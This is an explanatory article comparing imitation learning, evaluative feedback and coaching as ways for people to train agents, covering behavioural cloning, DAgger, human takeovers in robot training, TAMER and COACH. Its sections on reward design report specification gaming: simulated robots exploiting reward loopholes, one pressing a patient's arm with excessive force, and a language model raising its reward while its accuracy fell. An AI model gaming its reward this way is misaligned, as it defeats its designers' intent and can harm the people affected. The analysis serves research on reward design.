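# Coaching, imitation learning and evaluative feedback: three ways for people to supervise a learning agent

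## The agent, the task and the human supervisor

Imitation learning, evaluative feedback and coaching are three ways for a person to train an agent, a program or robot that chooses actions to carry out a task. In imitation learning, the person performs the task and the agent learns to copy the performance. In evaluative feedback, the person watches the agent act and scores what it has done. In coaching, the person advises the agent on what to do next as it acts, and the agent must later do the task without advice. Researchers have applied these methods to game-playing programs, robots and language models, often combining them in one system. They describe all three with terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

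### States, actions and rewards

In one example task, an agent starts in one cell of an eight-by-eight maze and has to reach a goal in another. There are walls between some of the cells, and the shortest route takes 20 moves. In every cell the agent can try to go up, down, left or right, but if it moves into a wall, it stays where it is.

The *state* is the agent's situation at a given step, here the cell it occupies. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action in each state. For one goal in this maze, the policy fits in a table of 64 rows and four columns. A robot with a camera can encounter too many states for a table, so its policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. The policy also takes the *task* as an input, here the goal cell, so that one agent can learn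 to reach many goals. A *rollout* is one attempt, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) call this a trajectory.

A *reward* is a number attached to each step. The simplest choice for the maze is 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a rollout. With this reward, a 20-move rollout and a 2,000-move rollout both have a return of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter route. A *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, gives it one by multiplying each reward by γ once for every earlier step. At γ = 0.95, a 20-move route has a return of 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38, and a 40-move route has a return of about 0.14. A smaller γ gives later rewards less weight.

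Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, write the objective for an agent with many tasks in this way:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau),\; a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, \tau)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, \tau)\right]$$

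Training can change the parameters θ of the policy π_θ. The task τ comes from a distribution p(τ). At step t, the agent is in state s_t and draws action a_t from its policy, which depends on the state and the task. The reward for that step is r, and γ^t is the discount after t steps. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over tasks, the agent's random choices and any randomness in how the world responds.

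This formula doesn't identify the right move in any particular cell, so the agent has to find it by trying. Suppose the agent begins by choosing among the four moves at random, and the walls leave only one 20-move route. Its first 20 moves will follow that route with probability 4⁻²⁰. If every rollout stops after 20 moves, the agent needs on average about 1.1 trillion rollouts to receive its first reward. A computer running a million rollouts a second would take nearly 13 days.

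Longer rollouts make the goal easier to reach by chance. With no limit on its moves, a random walker in this maze reaches the goal in at most 5,120 moves on average, because it can wander back out of dead ends. But a single score of 1 after several thousand moves is poor evidence of which moves helped, and wandering works at all only because the maze has just 64 cells. Trial and error does very well where attempts are quick and harmless and the score is exactly right, which is true of Go but not of a robot's work in a kitchen. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) cites a Go agent that learned purely by playing itself and outperformed one that had first imitated human experts.

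### Why a programmed reward is often not enough

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward which exactly matches the true aim of a task is often sparse, with 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that designers therefore tend to replace it with a denser reward that is easier to learn from. Much of the trouble with reward design starts with this substitution.

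In the maze, a programmer might add 0.1 for every move that brings the agent nearer to the goal, counting cells across and down. If a rollout can last up to 1,000 moves and rewards are not discounted, an agent that takes the 20-move route earns at most 2.7, because the rollout ends at the goal and no more than 17 of the moves bring the agent nearer. An agent that steps towards the goal and back 500 times earns 50. Booth and colleagues observed experts designing rewards and found that this kind of mistake was typical. The experts judged how good each action was in each state on its own, while the learning algorithm maximised the total reward. The study also found that designers could overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings.

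DeepMind (2020) called behaviour that exploits such a loophole at the expense of the intended outcome *specification gaming*, and blamed the task description, since the algorithm is doing what it was built to do. Better automation has not closed the loopholes. Large language models can now write reward functions as computer code, train a policy on each, and revise the code based on the results. The rewards they produce typically score far above those that people write by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared such methods on simulated robots, and two of its authors then rated the resulting behaviour. On a humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written policy earned a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards.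 In a simulated care task, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The study is very small, with only two raters, but these failures are not subtle.

The same problem arises when the agent writes text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a reward that added together several independently awarded components. The model could therefore gain points for desirable-looking habits without getting the answer right. In one run, accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward stood at 0.50, so a person watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

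Some aims also cannot be measured directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives the example of a car passenger's comfort, for which a programmer has to find a measurable stand-in that the agent may learn to exploit. The paper's procedure for weighting the parts of a reward relies on a person judging which of two hypothetical rollouts is better. Even a reward that is measurable and sound can be expensive. Watkins and colleagues note that several of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning relied on considerable expertise and on elaborate equipment for measuring what the agent had done. All of these cases require human judgement, and the schemes differ in the form it takes and when it is given.

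### Three ways to help, and four questions to ask of them

In **imitation learning**, the person steers through the maze to the goal, and the agent trains on the recorded moves, for instance by supervised learning (behavioural cloning). In **evaluative feedback**, the person watches the agent wander and marks its moves or whole rollouts as good or bad. The agent then shifts towards the behaviour marked good, sometimes using a reward model that predicts the person's scores. In **coaching**, the person gives advice such as "go up" or "head for the gap in the fourth row" while the agent is still on its way. Watkins and colleagues formalise this by adding an advice channel to the standard reinforcement learning problem.

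Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) define advice as any teaching signal that a person can communicate without executing the task, which includes evaluative feedback. They distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. "Advice" in the narrower sense of information about what to do next corresponds to their "guidance". There is also a well-known algorithm named COACH that learns from evaluative feedback.

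The three schemes differ in what the human must be able to do, when they must do it, what they give the agent, and what the agent can do once the human has left.

Demonstration requires the most ability, because the person must complete the task using controls that produce a usable record. The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs* points out that this often takes an expert and sometimes costly equipment, such as a virtual-reality rig for operating a robot remotely. Watkins and colleagues could not obtain human demonstrations for one of their test problems, a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Scoring requires only that the person can tell good behaviour from bad, as a sports trainer can when judging an athlete they could never match. Even that is not always easy. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed closely about whether a robot had completed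 its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less about whether it had done so naturally (0.54). A coach has to know a useful next step, but not how to carry it out. For example, someone with a map of the maze can point to the next turning without knowing how to move the robot's legs.

How long the person has to stay depends on when their input is needed. They can record a demonstration before the agent exists and need not stay afterwards. They can give a score only once there is some behaviour to judge, though this can be much sooner than the reward in a game like chess, which comes only with the result. Live advice is the most demanding because it is useful only before the agent has made its choice. In an intermediate case, which Najar and Chetouani call corrective feedback, the person waits until the agent makes a wrong move and then supplies the move it should have made.

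A demonstration gives the agent an action for every state on the route, while a score only rates something the agent has already tried. If the agent steps left and the person marks the step as bad, the mark does not distinguish between the three other moves. Watkins and colleagues make this limitation central to their case for coaching. They point out that an agent may be one short detour from a valuable position, and a single number cannot convey "right and up". Advice can, but only to an agent that already connects the advice with the right behaviour. "Go up" is a meaningless input to an untrained policy, so someone must first train the agent to interpret it.

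The last question is the standard for judging the other three. An agent that reaches the goal of a maze by obeying 20 instructions such as "up" and "left" may have learned only how to follow instructions. Watkins and colleagues therefore require a final policy that chooses its actions from the state and the task alone, with advice available only during training. The fair test is to return the agent to the start, give it no advice, and count how often it reaches the goal over repeated attempts. The same test works for an agent trained on demonstrations or scores.

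### Whose behaviour the data record

It matters whose behaviour produces the training data. Data are *on-policy* when they come from the policy currently being trained, and *off-policy* when they come from any other source, such as an older version of the agent, a different program or a person. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes, the policy that gathers the data can differ from the one the agent is learning.

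A demonstration is off-policy data. Its main advantage is that it contains a success, which the random agent with its 20-move limit would have needed a trillion rollouts to find. But a perfect 20-move run passes through only 21 cells, including the goal, and records a move in 20 of them. It leaves no record for the other 43 cells. If the trained agent slips into a side passage that the demonstrator never visited, it must guess. Researchers call this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the agent later meets *covariate shift*, and Zhang and colleagues list the errors that build up from it among the major drawbacks of behavioural cloning. A reinforcement learner has a related difficulty with other people's data. It cannot work out the value of an action that nobody in the data took, and a competent demonstrator never shows where a dead end leads.

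On-policy data, by contrast, come from the agent's own rollouts. These pass through the cells where the agent tends to go wrong, so a person who scores or corrects them is helping where the agent needs it. Early on, however, nearly all the rollouts are failures, and a person still has to watch them. Rollouts also go out of date once the policy changes, because the agent then visits different cells.

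Coached rollouts fall between the two. The agent chooses every move itself, but it receives advice as an extra input and would have gone somewhere else without it. For the final, unaided policy, a live-coached rollout therefore resembles a demonstration, because it shows the good route and few of the mistakes the agent would make alone. Watkins and colleagues also try a variant in which the unaided policy acts alone and the coach adds advice to the recording afterwards. They call the live version "on-policy" and the variant "off-policy". The textbook definition would reverse these labels for the unaided policy, because the variant's states come from that policy acting alone.

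## Imitation learning: the human shows what to do

In imitation learning, the agent trains on a recording that pairs each state with the action the person took there. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, use the term more broadly for any method that trains a sequential decision-maker on a teacher's input, including scores. That definition would make evaluative feedback a form of imitation learning, so comparing the two requires the narrower sense, in which the teacher supplies actions.

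### From a recording to a policy

Behavioural cloning treats the recording as a supervised learning problem. Given n demonstrations of T steps each, it looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the objective, in slightly different symbols, as

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

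Here s and a are the state and action at step t of demonstration i, and Π is the set of candidate policies, such as those given by every setting of a neural network's parameters. Each term is a penalty that is zero if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the maze, an untrained policy that gives four moves equal probability has a loss of 1.39 per move, or 27.7 for a 20-move demonstration. A policy that gives every recorded move a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.2 for the same demonstration. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, programmers often instead use the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.

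The loss has a term for every step, so the person must supply an action at every step, through an interface that records it in the form the agent will use. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a two-armed robot that receives new joint positions 50 times a second, so a 200-second demonstration contains 10,000 sets of joint positions. These are too many to type in, so a person steers the arms by remote control while a computer records the positions.

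The agent learns which action goes with which observed state, but not what the action was for. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained a car to weave between parked cars using seven readings: its position across the road, its heading, its speed, the distance to each edge of its lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. Suppose a driver changes lanes early because of a second parked car beyond the first. The readings leave out the second car, so the recording shows an early lane change with no visible cause, and the agent learns to make it whether or not a second car is there. Better sensors would fix this example, but the loss would still contain nothing about the driver's aim. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from the demonstrations, as an estimate of the driver's aim, and then trains the agent to maximise it.

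### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of a slip at each step. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. How much a slip matters depends on what happens after it.

*π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of work by Amin and colleagues, explains how covariate shift makes a robot's mistakes compound. The robot puts its gripper in slightly the wrong place, or knocks something over. The scene now differs a little from those in the training data, so the next mistake is more likely and may be larger, which takes the robot even further from the training data.

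The length of the task then matters a great deal. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. If the policy recovered from every slip at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a general bound. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy π disagrees with the expert's policy π\*, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. Then

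$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

In the worst case, all the errors come at the start. If the error rate averages ε over T steps, the probability of an error on the first step can be as high as Tε, and that error can spoil all T steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most that any policy could incur, so it guarantees nothing. The bound can't be tightened in general, because in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

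### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

The obvious remedy is to find out what the expert would do in the states where the agent ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins with ordinary demonstrations and a policy cloned from them. The agent then runs that policy and records the states it visits, and the expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there. The new pairs join all the earlier data, the agent trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. If the agent wanders into a side passage of the maze, the expert's label for that cell is the move that leads back out. (The expert can also be a program, or a policy that receives advice.)

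For a policy trained this way, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the *agent* visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the maze, each move has a cost of 1 and a wrong step adds at most two moves, one out and one back, so u is 2. A 1% error rate over 100 steps then adds a cost of at most 2, where the earlier bound allowed 100. On a cliff path, a single wrong step can ruin everything that follows, so u is about as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again.

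The guarantee for DAgger depends on further assumptions. Its ε is the error rate of the best single policy in Π on all the states gathered, which may be high if the network cannot represent what the expert does in them. The proof also requires the loss to be strongly convex, which it is not in the parameters of a deep network. Under the theorem, the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT with unlimited data in each round, and on the order of u²T² with limited data, though Ross and colleagues expected that a finer analysis could reduce the latter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns against reading DAgger's bounds as a promise about performance on finite data. The original experiments covered two video games and a handwriting-recognition task, and DAgger outperformed the earlier methods in both games.

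### Later theory: when length matters less, and when it matters more

The quadratic bound makes behavioural cloning look worse than it often is. Foster and colleagues explain part of the gap. They assume that the expert is deterministic, that Π contains the expert's policy, and that training minimises the logarithmic loss given above. If J now stands for expected return, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

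$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. T does not appear in the bound. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, R is 1 and the bound does not grow with the task's length. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly. Researchers previously thought that linear growth required going back to the expert.

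The proof is based on whole rollouts instead of single steps. Until the agent first disagrees with the expert, the two behave identically, so the chance that a rollout contains any disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. More demonstrations reduce that chance, and the resulting bound does not depend on the length of the task. Longer demonstrations also contain more recorded actions, so under these assumptions the slip rate falls to compensate for the extra length, whereas the example with the 1% slips assumed that the rate stays the same.

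One condition for this result is that the agent uses the same policy at every step, as nearly all modern systems do. If it had to learn a separate policy for each step, |Π| would grow with T and DAgger could regain its advantage. When the policy is shared across steps, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on the result for every set of policies.

The assumption that Π contains the expert's policy is the hardest to accept for human demonstrators, who can act on things the agent cannot observe. In the experiments, the assumption held by design because the expert was a trained neural network and the imitator had the same architecture. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, it did grow, and the proposed explanation is that longer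 sequences need a more complex policy. People may also act differently in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that with such an inconsistent expert and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, even for interactive methods.

They also describe a two-step task in which interaction helps for a reason unrelated to length. The expert's first action is very hard to predict, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger can ignore the first action and learn the correction, but behavioural cloning has to learn the first action because the demonstrations contain no mistakes to correct.

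Imitation is much harder when actions are continuous, as they are for most robots. A cloned agent can match the expert's move in a maze exactly, but its steering angle in a car will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree. Every rollout then contains a disagreement, so the argument about whole rollouts no longer applies. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct tasks in which the agent's error, relative to its error on the expert's own states, grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though disturbances in these systems die out on their own and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The result holds for any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone, whatever the training algorithm.

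In one construction, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other. An agent that did nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing and acting at random both produced larger errors than the cloned policies at first, but smaller errors by the end.

This is a worst case. The walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, but it did no worse on longer tasks. The agent can also avoid the problem by committing to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) or by using a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. More varied demonstrations can help too. *Action Chunking and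 Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both chunking and varied demonstrations, and cites earlier work that adds noise while the expert is demonstrating. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable, no method can rule out exponential growth in error from demonstrations alone. For some physical tasks, then, the agent needs either practice or further help from the expert.

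### Takeovers

DAgger is awkward for a human expert. In its simplest form, the agent acts while the person only supplies labels. In a driving task, for example, the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. People rely on seeing the results of their actions, so labels given this way may be poor. DAgger can also carry out the expert's action on some steps, chosen at random, but Kelly and colleagues argue that this feels like a delay in the controls and can lead the person to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do.

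An alternative, human-gated DAgger, lets the person decide when to step in. The agent drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and hands back control. Only the actions from these takeovers are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues began with a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, then compared human-gated DAgger, ordinary DAgger and further behavioural cloning over five rounds of 2,000 actions each. In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily, judged by how often the car hit an obstacle or left the road. It needed fewer than 2,000 actions in the last round because the agent seldom got into trouble. Ordinary DAgger became erratic in the later rounds as the agent took more control, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived delay had spoiled the labels. The simulated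 test used only eight layouts of parked cars, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also trained a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. Human-gated DAgger does not suit tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react in time.

*Physical AI* lists takeovers as one of three kinds of interactive imitation, along with DAgger's labelling of every state and systems in which the robot signals for help when its own estimates cross a threshold. In the third kind, the person doesn't have to watch constantly, but the method works only as well as the robot's estimates.

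### Recap: demonstrations, takeovers and practice

The most prominent recent method to use takeovers is Recap, which Amin and colleagues developed at Physical Intelligence. It trains a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They call the resulting model π∗0.6, and the company describes its training as demonstration, coaching and practice.

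Recap starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. It trains a policy and a *value function*, a second network that predicts the total reward over the rest of a rollout. People label each rollout a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the last, then 0 for a success or a large penalty for a failure. In a successful rollout, the correct value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

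The value function makes it possible to judge individual actions in a rollout that has only one label. The *advantage* of an action at step t is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

V is the predicted value of the robot's observation o, and N is 50 when the robot is learning a specific task. The robot loses 50 in reward over those 50 steps. If it is 80 steps closer to finishing by then, the advantage is +30. A bad grasp can receive a negative advantage even if the failure it causes comes much later.

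Recap then labels each action. If the advantage is above a threshold, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" as an extra input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". For most tasks, the threshold is set so that about 40% of the robot's new data is labelled positive. The policy trains on both kinds of action by supervised learning, and in use it always receives the positive label. It therefore imitates the better part of its data without discarding the rest. Like advice, the label is an extra input, but it never changes in use, so it carries no information about what the robot should do next.

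For each new task, the model first trains on demonstrations of that task, all labelled positive. The robot then practises alone in some rollouts, while in others a person watches and takes over when it makes a mistake. Recap labels every takeover action positive, whatever the value function predicts. In the later conference version, *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) compare this to DAgger, which treats the expert as correct. They also concede that operators are not always right and that interrupting a robot can be disruptive. The value function and the policy then train again on all the data for the task, and the robot can begin another round.

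The results improved at every stage: pre-training with advantage labels, then demonstrations of the task, then practice. The table shows the data from practice and the results afterwards.

| Task | Rollouts in practice | Final success rate | Change in successes per hour from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 alone in each of two rounds | Over 90% | Up by 50% |
| Folding varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 450 alone, 287 with takeovers | Below 90% | More than doubled |
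| Making a double espresso | 414 alone, 429 with takeovers | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 alone and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds | About 90% for folding and for labelling | Fell after the first round, doubled after the second |

On varied laundry and espresso, practice also roughly halved the failure rate. The company's post reports that the espresso success rate more than doubled. But if the final success rate was over 90% and the failure rate had halved, the robot was already succeeding at least 80% of the time, so its success rate could not have doubled. The gains in speed are better supported, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

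It is unclear how much of this came from the takeovers. The robot improved at folding T-shirts and shorts over two rounds without any. In a test added in the 2026 version, a model trained on demonstrations and takeovers, but not on the robot's own rollouts, did worse than the full method. But that test uses the T-shirt and shorts task, and the team collected no takeovers for that task, according to the 2025 paper. In another experiment, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. This came from practice without any takeovers, according to the main text of the 2025 paper, but the appendix lists 658 rollouts with corrections for the same experiment. Amin and colleagues report that a mixture of takeovers and solo practice generally works best. This is plausible, but no published comparison removes only the takeovers.

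### Is a takeover coaching?

Physical Intelligence has a reasonable case for calling takeovers coaching. The company argues that a good teacher first shows a student how to do something, then corrects the mistakes the student makes when trying it. A takeover happens while the robot is working, so it can correct the robot's own mistakes, which a demonstration recorded beforehand cannot do. The person also has to judge which mistakes are worth correcting, which is a large part of a coach's job in the everyday sense of the word.

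However, a takeover requires the same skills as a demonstration, because the person must be able to do the rest of the task using the robot's controls. Someone who can see that the robot should pick up the cup by its handle, but who cannot operate the arms, has no way to help. The robot also has nothing to interpret, since it stops choosing its actions during the takeover and later trains to reproduce the person's. Celemin and colleagues describe a tennis teacher who demonstrates a stroke, shows the student a better version of their attempt, and then gives spoken advice on its angle or force. A takeover is like the better version of the stroke, while the spoken advice leaves the student to work out the movement. Amin and colleagues seem to have reconsidered the word "coaching", since their 2025 paper refers to "DAgger-style coaching" and the 2026 version changes this to "DAgger-style corrections".

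Some systems share control instead of handing it over. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's actions with the policy's, and other systems let the person push on the robot while it moves. The robot keeps acting, as it would under a coach, but the person supplies part of the movement.

Takeovers and shared control are therefore both interactive imitation, even if their developers call them something else, while coaching means giving advice that the agent must turn into actions itself. Imitation and coaching are most alike in the maze, where the advice "go up" is also the name of a move. The person is giving a one-step demonstration if training stores "up" as the correct action for that cell, and coaching if the policy receives "up" as an input and has to learn what to do with it.

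## Evaluative feedback: the human scores what was done

In evaluative feedback, the agent attempts the task and a person judges what it did. The person can give a *live score* for the agent's last few actions while it is still working. Some systems accept any number between −1 and 1, others only "correct" or "wrong", and Najar and Chetouani list systems where people give the score by button, voice, gesture or brain recording. In a *comparison*, the person watches two rollouts, or short clips of them, and picks the better one. An *end-of-task mark* records only whether a whole rollout succeeded. Examples are the labels that Recap uses to train its value function and a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer.

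Knox and Stone point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that scoring suits robots with too many moving parts for a simple set of controls, because the person judges the task without performing it. The agent learns which of its own behaviours to repeat, and it can become better than its teacher. Zhang and colleagues cite agents trained on human scores that outplayed their trainers at an Atari game. However, the agent has to find a good move by chance before anyone can give it a high score.

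Scoring moves as the agent makes them greatly reduces trial and error. In the eight-by-eight maze, each of the 63 cells other than the goal has four moves, for a total of 252. A person who marked each move once as right or wrong would have told the agent all it needs to know to reach that goal.

The difficulty is deciding what a score means. An algorithm can treat +1 as a reward to accumulate, as a label on one action, or as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour, and this choice can determine whether the agent learns the task.

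### Why sensible scores can send an agent in circles

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the obvious first attempt is to use the person's scores as the rewards. Suppose a trainer in the maze gives +1 for a step along the route and −0.5 for a step back. These scores are sensible as comments on the two steps, but the penalty is too small to cancel the reward, so an agent gains 0.5 each time it steps forward and back. As with the programmed reward for moving nearer to the goal, the agent gets more from circling than from finishing, with 250 points in 1,000 moves against 20 for following the route.

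Discounting changes where the agent circles but doesn't stop the circling. At γ = 0.95, circling at the start of the route is worth 5.4 points and walking to the goal is worth 12.8, so the agent heads for the goal. But in the last cell before the goal, finishing is worth 1 point and stepping back and forth for ever is worth 4.6, so the agent circles there instead. Finishing is better only if γ is below about 0.82.

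A trainer could prevent this by making the scores around every possible loop add up to zero or less. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people do this by asking 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person scored 24 moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The scores around a six-step loop that follows the path and returns through the garden added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Of the participants, 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing, so they had not simply assumed that dogs ignore the future.

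Seventeen people scored roughly as if labelling each move right or wrong. Another 17 rewarded a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so a learner that maximises reward could keep collecting it by pacing up and down. Only one person's scores suited a learner that adds them up.

Scoring isolated moves by 24 different dogs is an odd way to teach, so Ho and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. On the last day the dog walked the loop. The average total fell to +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total. The researchers had fixed the dog's movements in advance, so no trainer saw the dog learn to exploit the scores, and some might have scored differently if they had. Still, most people's first instinct is to use a score to tell the learner whether an action was correct. Ho, Cushman and colleagues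 made this conclusion the title of a later paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

Trainers sometimes also use scores to steer what the agent will do next. Najar and Chetouani recount that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal saw this in experiments where people trained an agent in a virtual kitchen using only scores, which the agent treated as rewards. If a trainer presses "good" because the agent is turning towards the right cupboard, an algorithm that treats scores as feedback on past actions will credit whatever the agent did before it turned. The agents learned significantly better once their trainers had a separate channel for guidance.

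### TAMER: predicting the score

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, is Knox and Stone's method for learning from live scores. It avoids loops by not adding the scores up. Its premise is that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it, so the agent need not work them out again. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score the trainer would give for action a in state s, and it then acts greedily on the predictions:

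$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \hat{H}(s_t, a)$$

In the last cell of the maze, the agent compares +1 for finishing with −0.5 for stepping back, so it finishes. Choosing by the immediate score alone is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero.

Fitting Ĥ is ordinary supervised learning. In the 2009 experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum of features of the state and action, written w · φ(s, a). When a score h arrives, the agent compares it with the prediction and adjusts the weights:

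$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl(h - w\cdot\phi(s,a)\bigr)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The step size α controls how far each score moves the weights. If no score arrives, the agent leaves the weights unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or already be satisfied. The agent usually needs no random exploration, because if it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps marking that action down until the prediction for some other action is higher.

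Trainers take time to react, so their scores arrive late. In Mountain Car, one of the two test tasks, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer pressed a key, the action they meant to score was several steps old. TAMER divides the credit for a score among recent actions according to how likely each was to be the target, and gives none to anything that happened less than 0.2 seconds before the score. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a score arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three eighths each. The update uses the features of these steps, weighted by their credit.

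The other task was Tetris. Nine people trained agents, and after two practice runs each, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines in the third game. Most trainers stopped scoring by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further. Algorithms that search directly for a good policy by trial and error have cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. In Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents that did better than a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five attempts and about as well after that. Trainers with no computer science background did at least as well as the others. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the method may need changes where a trainer can't judge an action soon after it happens, because the behaviour is hidden or its results come late.

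People also differ in what they mean by saying nothing. According to work that Zhang and colleagues review, some trainers praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others criticize mistakes and say nothing about correct actions. The instructions trainers receive can also change what their silence means. TAMER ignores silence, which is safe but discards any information it carries.

A method called Advise goes further in treating scores as messages, since it weighs them as evidence. It counts how many more times the trainer has called an action right than wrong, and calls the difference Δ. If each judgement is correct with probability C, the probability that the action is a good one is

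$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If a trainer is right 80% of the time and an action has received three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is 98%. Further praise makes the agent more certain but gives it no reason to go back and collect more.

### COACH: scores relative to what the agent usually does

TAMER's predictions depend only on the state and the action, which implies that the same action in the same state always deserves the same score. But human teachers may praise a beginner for a stroke that they would criticise in an expert.

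MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found the same pattern in people who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the final round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average score for the first step was +9.8 from trainers whose dog had previously done worse, −18.3 from those whose dog had taken the same route before, and −10.8 from those whose dog had previously done better. Whether the same step got a positive or negative score on average depended on what the dog had done before.

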